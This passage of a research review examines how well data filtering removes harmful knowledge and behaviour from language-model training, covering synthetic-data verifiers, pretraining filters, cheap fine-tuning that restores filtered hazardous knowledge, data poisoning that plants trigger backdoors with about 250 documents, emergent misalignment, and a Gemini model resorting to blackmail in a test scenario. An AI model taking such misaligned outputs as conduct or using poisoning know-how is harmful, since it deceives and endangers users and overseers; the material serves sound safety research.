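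More data can also make the model worse when the verifier is weak. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, the model trained with one weak verifier was most accurate with about 10,000 accepted examples and became less accurate as more were added. This may be because a larger sample reduces random error but reproduces the verifier's systematic mistakes more faithfully.

### Where a biased verifier leads the loop

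Those systematic mistakes dominate when training continues for many rounds. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, using linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a sum of inputs multiplied by learned weights. Their verifier uses its own estimate of the right weights, which they call its knowledge centre. It accepts a synthetic example if it lies close enough to what those weights predict. The verifier's bias is the distance between its knowledge centre and the true weights, and its selectivity is how close an example must be to be accepted.

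In the first round, even a biased verifier can help. The initial model learned from limited real data, so its weights contain random error. Rejecting implausible examples reduces that error in the next model but adds some bias. The new model improves if the reduction in error outweighs the added bias and enough synthetic examples remain after filtering.

Over many rounds, the model moves towards the verifier's knowledge centre. After k rounds, its expected squared distance from that centre is at most ρ^(2k) times its original value, plus sampling error, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the sampling error vanishes and the model converges on the knowledge centre, whether or not that centre matches the truth. A stricter verifier only speeds up this convergence.

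An invented example shows how early gains can reverse. Suppose the true weight is 0, the verifier's centre is 1 and the model starts at −3. If each round halves the distance to the centre, the weight moves to −1, then 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then climbs towards 1, so a developer who stopped checking after the second round would wrongly conclude that the loop had worked.

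Yi and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. An unbiased verifier leads the model to the truth, and a strongly biased one leaves it worse than it was at the start. With a mildly biased verifier, which they consider the most realistic case, the model improves at first and then levels off or declines.

They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. In each round, a verifier kept the 10% that looked most realistic for each digit. When the verifier had learned from 60,000 real images, the generator's FID, a measure of how far its images differ from real ones, fell quickly and then levelled off. Its best FID was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, image quality levelled off earlier or declined, and without a verifier it degraded severely. In a 15-round test on news summaries,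 a small language model improved at first and then levelled off when an ideal selector chose its training data. Without selection, it made no meaningful progress.

For harm, the theory suggests that a consistent error matters more than an occasional one. If a filter always accepts fraud advice written in a professional tone, repeated training could make such advice more common. But the comparison is imperfect, because the verifier in the theory rejects examples on both sides of its centre and so pulls the model towards one point. A harm filter removes what it classifies as harmful and may treat all the answers it accepts alike, so it can let harmful answers through without pulling the model towards any particular kind of harm.

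### When stricter checking does damage

A verifier can also do damage without making any mistakes. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) study a verifier that has access to the true answers and accepts an example exactly when its answer's error is below a chosen threshold. They ask how strict that threshold should be.

A filter's effect depends partly on which parameters the developer retrains. In partial fine-tuning, some parameters stay frozen and keep their original errors. Tightening the filter's threshold improves the model at first, because the accepted answers are more accurate. Beyond some point, too few examples remain to average out the disturbance from the frozen parameters, and the error rises again.

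The variety of the generated answers also matters. If a model always gives nearly the same answer, a strict verifier mainly accepts examples the model already got right, which teach it little. More random variation produces some answers that correct the model's errors, but too much adds noise. Sheen and Zhou tested this on a task in which a model rates how similar two sentences are, using 32,000 synthetic ratings per run. Error was lowest at an intermediate threshold and an intermediate amount of random variation. The verifier in this test was imperfect because the human ratings used as true answers were noisy.

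The analysis of repeated training covers only retraining of all parameters. Let δ be the threshold and σ the typical size of the random variation. If δ is small enough compared with σ, and enough examples survive the filter, each round multiplies the upper bound on the squared error inherited from the first model by 2(δ/σ)⁴ / 9. Some sampling error remains, but it stays bounded. If the threshold is loose, the inherited error fades slowly, and the number of rounds needed to reduce it by a fixed proportion grows at least as fast as (δ/σ)².

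These results qualify the finding that strictness affects only the speed of the loop. In a single round, a stricter verifier also changes which examples the model is trained on, and that can increase its error. A strict harm filter might have a similar effect if it removed most answers to difficult prompts and left mainly answers to prompts that the teacher already handled safely. Sheen and Zhou studied prediction error and did not test this.

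### Curators with other aims

People also act as filters when developers train models on the outputs that users choose. Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that if users choose according to stable preferences, repeated training on their choices moves the model towards the outputs they like best. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) examines what happens if some of the choices are careless or hostile.

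Let u be the weight that genuine users give to an output, so that an output with twice the weight is twice as likely to be chosen. Let v be the weight that the other curators give it, and s the share of choices they make. If people choose from a large number of outputs, the update rule used by Wei and Zhang implies:

next mean of u = mean of u + (1 − s) × Var(u) / mean of u + s × Cov(u, v) / mean of v

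The variance term is never negative, so genuine users raise the average. The effect of the other curators depends on the covariance, which is positive if they tend to favor the same outputs as genuine users. Random choices have zero covariance, so they slow the improvement without reversing it. If the other curators tend to favor what genuine users dislike, the covariance is negative, and the model may no longer converge on what genuine users want.

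An image experiment showed the same difference. When 20% of the preference labels were flipped at random, the model still produced a reasonable number of images from the users' favorite categories, although results varied between runs. When the flips were chosen to work against the users, it mostly produced images from the least popular categories. Adding real images moved its output closer to the real data but did not align it with the users' preferences.

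If each new model exactly reproduced the distribution of its selected training data, as this theory assumes, any filter that keeps harmless text more readily than harmful text would reduce harm in every round, provided no new harm entered. In the model of the harmful share, this assumption means a = 1 and c = 0, so the condition q < 1 becomes m < 1 − f, which every filter better than chance satisfies. With a larger carry-over factor or any hidden carry-over, being better than chance no longer guarantees that a filter reduces harm in every round.

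Interactions between models can further weaken the effect of curation. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train partly on each other's output. If both also use enough real data, the system stabilises. More curation brings a single model that learns only from its own output closer to its users' preferences, but it does not always do so when two models interact. A change in one model alters the other's training data, and the resulting change in the other model can weaken or reverse the intended effect.

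In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues increased the share of human-curated data for the first of two models. When the models influenced each other weakly, both came closer to their users' preferences. When the influence was strong, the first model still improved but the second got worse. The study concerns preferences rather than harm, but it suggests that a developer who tests a filter only on its own model could miss effects on other models that train on that model's output.

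## Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining data with faulty labels

Pretraining experiments offer some evidence on the loop model's carry-over factor. Researchers delete a subject from the training text, train a model from scratch on what remains, and test how much the model still learns about the subject. These experiments cover one round of training, use mostly human-written text, and measure knowledge rather than behavior.

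Developers already filter pretraining data in this way. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists the practice among five current safeguards against misuse by non-state actors. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights (its learned parameters) openly. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, but has to supply any knowledge it never acquired.

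### Deleting medicine from web pages

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous skills. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects, especially biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using proportionally more text for larger models.

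The study compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The document filter deletes a whole page if a classifier judges it medical. The study tested two versions of the token filter. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

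Whether a filter removes tokens or whole documents matters because medical text is scattered. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical. A document filter therefore deletes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

Nobody had labelled medical tokens by hand, so Rathi and Radford labelled them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them activated strongly on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features. A small classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 0.894 on test pages,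 compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model.

The document classifier scored higher, at 0.941, but made a worse filter. The two scores measure performance on different tasks, and even a perfect document classifier would delete the harmless parts of medical pages. But among token classifiers set to flag the same 20% of tokens, those with better scores made better filters.

The researchers measured the effect using loss, which is lower when a model predicts a kind of text better. They estimated how much computing power (compute) an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical articles. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal, the unfiltered model would need less than one 7,000th of the compute used to train the filtered model. With document filtering, it would need about one 30th.

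The 7,000-fold figure is probably less exact than it looks. In a series like this, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. A larger gap seems to require extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one in the series.

Filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss on non-biomedical subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. When the largest models wrote their own answers to consumers' medical questions, those trained with token filtering were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Document filtering harmed the answers less.

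### Random errors in the labels

Rathi and Radford then corrupted the labels on purpose. Their best token classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89% of tokens. They flipped its decisions at random, from medical to harmless and the reverse, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each level of noise. If x is the probability of a flip, a right label becomes wrong with probability x, and a wrong one becomes right with the same probability. The overall error rate is therefore:

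error rate = 0.11 × (1 − x) + 0.89 × x = 0.11 + 0.78x

The table shows how this would affect the training text, assuming for illustration that a fifth of all tokens are medical and that the miss rate and false-alarm rate both equal the overall error rate.

| Labels flipped | Error rate | Medical share after filtering | Text kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 3.0% | 73% |
| 5% | 15% | 4.2% | 71% |
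| 10% | 19% | 5.5% | 69% |
| 25% | 31% | 9.9% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 50% |

Label errors made filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford graph the compute slowdown at each noise level but don't list the values. The slowdown follows a power law, declining most steeply where the labels are still good. A small increase in the error rate therefore weakens the filter a lot when the labels are good, but matters little once they are poor. One possible reason, based on the table, is that flipping the first 10% of labels nearly doubles the medical share of the remaining text.

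The carry-over factor may therefore vary with the residue, although the loop model treats it as constant. If a model learns the most from the first few harmful documents the filter misses, a factor measured on heavily contaminated data will be too low for a nearly clean dataset.

Randomly flipped labels leave a thin sample of every medical topic in the training data, whereas a real filter's uneven misses could leave one specialty almost intact. For dangerous knowledge, missing most of one topic could be worse than the same number of misses scattered at random.

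### Lowering the threshold

A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it flags anything remotely medical. Suppose a fifth of the text is medical, and the classifier misses 30% of it (m = 30%) and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless text (f = 15%). After filtering, about 8% of the remaining text is medical. If a lower threshold changes the rates to m = 2% and f = 60%, the medical share falls to 1.2%, but only 40% of the harmless text survives. The developer would need to collect about twice as much raw text to keep as much harmless text as with the original threshold.

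Rathi and Radford tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters at a range of filtering thresholds. When the models were large enough, more aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping everything else. They explain this by saying that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and most, but not all, of the harmless text, and that large models learn efficiently enough from what is left. At any given model size, however, more aggressive filtering made performance worse across the board.

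The paper concludes that even bad classifiers can become good filters. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because it only moved the threshold of the paper's best classifier. With a poor classifier, some medical text may score lower than most harmless text, and no threshold would then catch that text without deleting almost everything.

Another test of poor labels used a small, weak model to label text, then trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the labels it learned from when it classified tokens, but less accurate when it classified documents. Giving every token the label of its document or sentence also worked nearly as well as labelling tokens separately. A developer with only coarse labels may therefore still be able to train a useful token filter.

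Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so filtering only the later data cannot make up for leaving the earlier data unfiltered.

### Filters for weapons-related text

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tested filters for removing actual dangerous knowledge, namely information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared six ways of scoring documents. The one that needed the least compute matched a list of hazardous names, and another used a simple classifier based on pairs of words. Two compared how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in weapons text predicted each document. The last two used language models to judge documents, either a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples or the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written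 rules.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model scanned it instead. Adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement. Adding Sonnet as a second step made the filter useless, and the model trained on the filtered data answered weapons-related questions slightly better than one trained without a filter.

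Chen and colleagues suspect the test data. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write both harmful and harmless examples, and real web pages may look quite different. A high score on one kind of text did not predict how well the classifier would work on another.

Filtering with the small model alone lowered the trained model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, science, code or prose, and results for mathematics were noisy. Even the model trained on unfiltered data scored less than nine points above guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter would affect a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues report the score threshold they chose, 0.939, but not the share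 of documents it removed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. They deliberately preferred false alarms to misses. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strong filter deleted all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text.

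The weak filter was identical in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared about half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) puts this classifier's recall at 98% and its precision at 44%. At those rates it deletes more harmless documents than harmful ones, but misses only one harmful document in 50.

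Models trained with either filter scored at about chance on questions about biological threats when they had to complete a text rather than pick a lettered answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read about them.

### How long the ignorance lasts

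Later training can restore what a filter removed. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing the erasure, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

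The UK AI Security Institute and its partners studied the question in protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and removed viral proteins from the data. They identified viral proteins by their recorded biological classification, so the filter did not rely on a text classifier.

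The filters worked selectively, especially in larger models. In one test, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 on viral proteins. The correlation rose by only 0.071 for a model trained without any viral proteins, although that model improved as much as the unfiltered one on other proteins.

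The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter deleted 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but damaged viral predictions only 1.6 times as much. Measured against the wider list, the narrow filter missed about 98% of the entries, yet it had more than 60% of the wide filter's effect on the study's test proteins. A single virus family accounted for most of the damage in the largest model, so a filter's effect can depend far more on which examples it misses than on how many.

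Fine-tuning on the deleted proteins then restored the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step runs against *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, so resistance that lasts for thousands of training steps can still be cheap to overcome. Both figures apply only if someone already has suitable data.

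Some of the ability also returned without any viral data. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. A gap remained because the same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model too. Even a filter that made no mistakes on the new data would not have prevented the filtered model's gain.

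These results mean that a clean pretraining corpus gives only temporary protection in a retraining loop. Each later generation adds text, and the model can still learn the deleted subject if enough of that text covers it.

### Training that tolerates missed examples

Shilov and colleagues tried to make the misses less damaging instead of reducing their number. Their method, selective gradient masking, sets aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject before training begins. During training, the developer divides the examples into three groups:

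- Examples labelled as harmful can change only the set-aside part.
- Examples labelled as harmless train the rest of the network while the set-aside part is switched off.
- Examples without a confident label train the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer sets the parameters in the set-aside part to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of the subject and leave the rest of the model intact.

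Harmful examples that the classifier missed are left unlabelled, so nothing forces the model to store what it learns from them in the set-aside part. But the labelled examples have already made that part good at the subject. The model therefore tends to use it when similar text appears, and training mostly adjusts the parts in use. In measurements on a trained model, unlabelled harmful examples produced much larger updates in the set-aside part than harmless ones did.

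The first experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep the model from learning Spanish. When an ordinary filter missed even a small percentage of the Spanish text, the model became noticeably better at Spanish. With gradient masking, the result was close to that of a perfect filter when 1% of the Spanish text was missed. When 20% was missed, or 144 million tokens, still with gradient masking, the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many.

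In the loop model's terms, the miss rate stays the same and the carry-over factor falls, at least for knowledge. The proportion that leaked through also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

A second experiment removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from an existing topic classifier, including its natural errors. The weak filter deleted only biology articles, while the strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same performance. A negative number means it would have needed more.

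| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Gradient masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the strict filter. It reduced general knowledge somewhat, whereas both filters improved it because the freed training time went to other articles. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues also varied both error rates across their full range. Gradient masking removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings. The exceptions were settings where the classifier caught every Spanish example.

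The method still needs some correctly labelled examples of the subject. In the Spanish experiment, the missed examples were a random selection, so they closely resembled the ones the classifier had caught. If a classifier always misses one kind of harmful text, the set-aside part of the network may never learn it well, and the missed examples might then train the rest. Shilov and colleagues did not test this case, and their largest model had only 254 million parameters.

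Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) later trained larger models, with up to 5 billion parameters, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added a separate removable module for each of several subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the data. When only part of the data had labels, switching off modules removed far more of the models' knowledge of each subject than filtering did.

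### The number of misses or their share

Because the residue r is a share, a larger corpus with the same residue has so far counted as equally clean. Research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful documents in training data, casts doubt on that. In *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to give models of every size a hidden reaction to a trigger phrase, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

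If a fixed number K of missed documents is enough to do harm, the filter has to let through fewer than K. A corpus of N documents with harmful share h contains hN harmful ones, so the condition is:

m < K / (hN)

The next table uses K = 250 and assumes that one document in 100,000 is harmful.

| Documents in corpus | Harmful documents | Highest tolerable miss rate | Missed at m = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
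| 100 million | 1,000 | 25% | 50 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 2.5% | 500 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 0.25% | 5,000 |

At a miss rate of 5%, the residue is about one in two million in all three rows, so the filter does equally well by share. But the number of documents it lets through is acceptable for the smallest corpus and 20 times too high for the largest. Shilov and colleagues conclude from the poisoning results that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers to keep the same protection.

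That conclusion holds if the number of harmful documents grows with the corpus. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and the developer then collects ten times as much clean text, there are still 1,000 to catch and the tolerable miss rate stays at 25%. The tolerable rate may also be lower than these figures, because 250 documents were enough in one set of experiments but are not a proven minimum for every attack.

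Planted triggers are probably a special case. All the planted documents link the same rare phrase to the same reaction, and no clean document contradicts that link, so adding clean text does little to weaken it. Knowledge of a subject, by contrast, consists of many facts spread over many documents, and a model learns little about one disease from a page about another that the filter missed.

Rathi and Radford's results fit this distinction. They used the same classifier at every scale, and their largest model trained on roughly 30 times as much text as their smallest, so the classifier must have missed about 30 times as many medical tokens for the largest model. Yet the benefit of filtering grew with scale, when it should have shrunk if a fixed number of medical tokens were enough to teach medicine.

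The number of missed documents still matters for what a model can do in absolute terms. The filtered models learned more medicine as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so a filter can seem increasingly effective compared with no filter even as the filtered model becomes more capable. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Some dangerous knowledge may depend on a handful of documents containing a step that is hard to find elsewhere, and in that case the number of missed documents is more informative than their share.

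### From human-written to model-written text

A filter's error rates may change when a developer uses it on synthetic data instead of web pages. Anthropic's classifiers similarly ranked differently on synthetic test documents than on real pages.

Model-written data can also change the number of harmful documents. A teacher can restate one fact in thousands of documents, so a single page that the filter missed in one generation could become many in the next. But a teacher that never learned a subject cannot easily write about it, unless it can search the web or its prompts contain the information. Filtering the teacher's own pretraining data well would then leave fewer harmful documents for the next filter to catch.

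There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment used synthetic children's stories, with Spanish versions translated by Claude 3 Haiku. Ordinary filtering lost its effect quickly as misses increased, much as it did with Rathi and Radford's web pages. But simple stories are a weak test, and neither experiment included a second generation of models.

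Knowledge is also easier to filter than behavior, because a text generally has to contain information about a subject to teach it. A model can pick up a behavior from text that doesn't visibly show it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found small sets of prompts where having a different teacher model write the answers removed an unwanted behavior, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not.

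## Removing unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data in Gemini and OLMo

Rosser and Lee (2026) showed in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* that filtering can remove an unwanted behaviour almost completely when it comes from a known set of bad examples. The same filters did little against most habits that a model acquires from ordinary fine-tuning data. For the controlled part of the study, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, filtered the mixture in several ways and trained a model on each result.

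### Narrow data, broad misbehavior

Risky financial advice is a useful test because fine-tuning on it affects behaviour well beyond finance, which is known as emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code caused troubling behaviour unrelated to code. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humanity.

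*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data. Both the prompts and the content of the answers must be outside that subject, and a loss of ability alone does not count. Filtering for the broad behavior therefore can't work, because the training data contain none of it. In the controlled test, the filter has to find the financial advice instead.

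### What each filter left behind

Rosser and Lee used four methods to score all 12,000 examples, and deleted the 6,000 with the highest scores each time:

- EK-FAC uses gradients, the parameter changes that training on an example would produce, to estimate how much each example contributed to the behavior.
- The activation method looks at how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity. It gives an example a high score if the change resembles the one on questions that bring out the behavior.
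- The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It learned from synthetic answers with and without the behavior.
- The LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads each example and scores it from −5 to 5.

They also tried random deletion and a perfect filter that used the true labels. The last column of the table shows how often the trained model then gave misaligned answers to eight standard questions, most of which are unrelated to finance.

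| Filter | Recall | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random deletion | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Every method deleted exactly as many examples as there were harmful ones, so it deleted one harmless example for each harmful one it missed. The miss rate, false-alarm rate and residue are therefore equal here, at 23.6% for the probe and 2.7% for the judge.

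A residue of 2.7% produced no visible misalignment, which is encouraging for filters. But the test consisted of 800 answers, 100 to each question. Seeing no misaligned answers in 800 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and at that rate a teacher that writes millions of answers could produce thousands of harmful ones.

EK-FAC caught 191 more harmful examples than the activation method, but the model trained on its filtered data gave misaligned answers twice as often. Chance variation among 800 answers is unlikely to explain the six-percentage-point gap, though differences between training runs might. If the gap is real, it mattered which examples the filter missed as well as how many, as it did with viral proteins in the pretraining experiments.

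The rates in the last column also don't capture every difference between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds that models with the same score on these eight questions can misbehave in different ways.

### Harmful examples with unequal effects

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether some harmful examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterwards, about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. They then used several methods to select a fifth of the examples for deletion, and trained 12 models for each method.

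Deleting a random fifth made almost no difference. Deleting the fifth that EK-FAC rated most influential lowered the rate to about 40%. Deleting the least influential fifth made the model worse, raising the rate to almost 55%, even though this removed over a thousand pieces of bad advice.

EK-FAC approximates a quantity called influence:

influence of example z = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) describes how the model's error on z changes as its parameters change, and ∇φ describes how the behavior of interest changes with them. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the total training error curves in each direction. An example has a large positive influence if training on it strengthens the behavior.

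The miss rate can be misleading when some examples have more influence than others. Suppose that 10 out of 100 harmful examples produce half of the total effect, and the other 90 contribute equally to the rest. A filter that misses only those 10 has a miss rate of 10% but leaves half of the effect. A filter that misses 30 of the others has a miss rate of 30% but leaves only about 17% of the effect. This calculation assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, which may not be true of real data.

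How harmful a text looks only partly predicts its influence. WildGuard, a widely used harm classifier, rated all the career examples as harmful, and deleting those it scored as most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. Paulo and colleagues also trained a model on an equal mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with a 99.98% chance of scoring a random bad example above a random good one. For EK-FAC, the chance was 91.71%, but filtering with it worked at least as well as filtering with WildGuard.

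In Rosser and Lee's test, by contrast, the LLM judge did far better than EK-FAC. The best kind of method differed between the two studies, but in both, a filter that detected more of the harmful examples sometimes had less effect on behavior.

In the career and education data, some examples also had a large influence on one model but a small influence on another. Filtering OLMo 3's data generally worked less well with other models' scores than with OLMo 3's own. A developer therefore can't identify the most damaging examples once and rely on that list for every later generation of models.

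Training on only 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of it, though the rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% was used. These examples were not diluted with harmless data, whereas the 163 that the LLM judge missed were mixed in with nearly 6,000 harmless ones.

### Ordinary habits in OLMo 3

In the controlled test, Rosser and Lee knew which examples caused the misbehaviour. For the main part of their study, they used real fine-tuning data from OLMo 3, where nobody knows which examples cause which behaviours.

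They trained a version of the model that took less compute to train, starting from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 that had completed pretraining and mid-training, a further stage on 100 billion tokens focused on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT data, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

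The study followed seven behaviors: using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, favoring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else. Most of these are habits, not harmful behaviors. For each behavior, Rosser and Lee deleted the 10% or 25% of examples that a method rated most responsible for it, then retrained the model. They compared the result with a model trained after deleting the same number of examples at random.

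For most behaviors, the targeted deletions did little or no better than random ones. The exception was refusal, which both the probe and the LLM judge could filter out. Filtering with the probe also seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had largely failed to learn to act as an assistant.

Deleting 2,500 training examples did not make the model use the phrase "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The methods may have missed some of the 50, but even the LLM judge, whose instructions explicitly described the phrase, made no difference.

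Rosser and Lee then trained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. The habits still appeared, including the liberal lean and the tendency to present both sides, though the habits of using bold type and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal did not increase until the researchers added the examples that the probe and judge had linked to it, so those examples probably do teach refusal.

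These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly brought out behaviors the model already had. Mid-training had included data similar to the SFT data. When Rosser and Lee made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay,", a common opening in its training data, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviors the difference disappeared entirely. Refusal did not increase with this opening, so the model seems to have learned it during fine-tuning.

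The habit of validating feelings fits this account less well. It also seems to have largely emerged during fine-tuning, but deleting examples of it from the data didn't remove it. When the researchers started from a model without mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for this habit, though less well than they had expected.

The reduced training limits how far these results apply. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers were even minimally usable as an assistant's, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model at the same stage. Each behavior test had only 100 questions, so it could easily have missed small effects. Training all the parameters on the full dataset might also teach habits that the reduced training only brought out.

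### Changing the teacher for Gemini

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found a similar problem in its own models, where fine-tuning data matters a lot. For *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), the team applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to two pretrained Gemini models and compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The results on most safety tests were very similar, though the team cautions that this may not hold for other model families.

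Engels and Nanda studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- Negative emotion is how intensely the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion is the share of answers that express doubt that the year is 2026, when the model has to summarise documents from that year. The test has 800 prompts.
- Blackmail is how often the model resorts to blackmail in a fictional office scenario, which the team itself describes as highly contrived.

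The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and collected four sets of answers. One set was the original answers, written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set, so that only the source of the answers differed.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher but not with the original OLMo answers, and the Kimi and GLM answers gave results similar to OLMo's. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's usual ones to OLMo's, but the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

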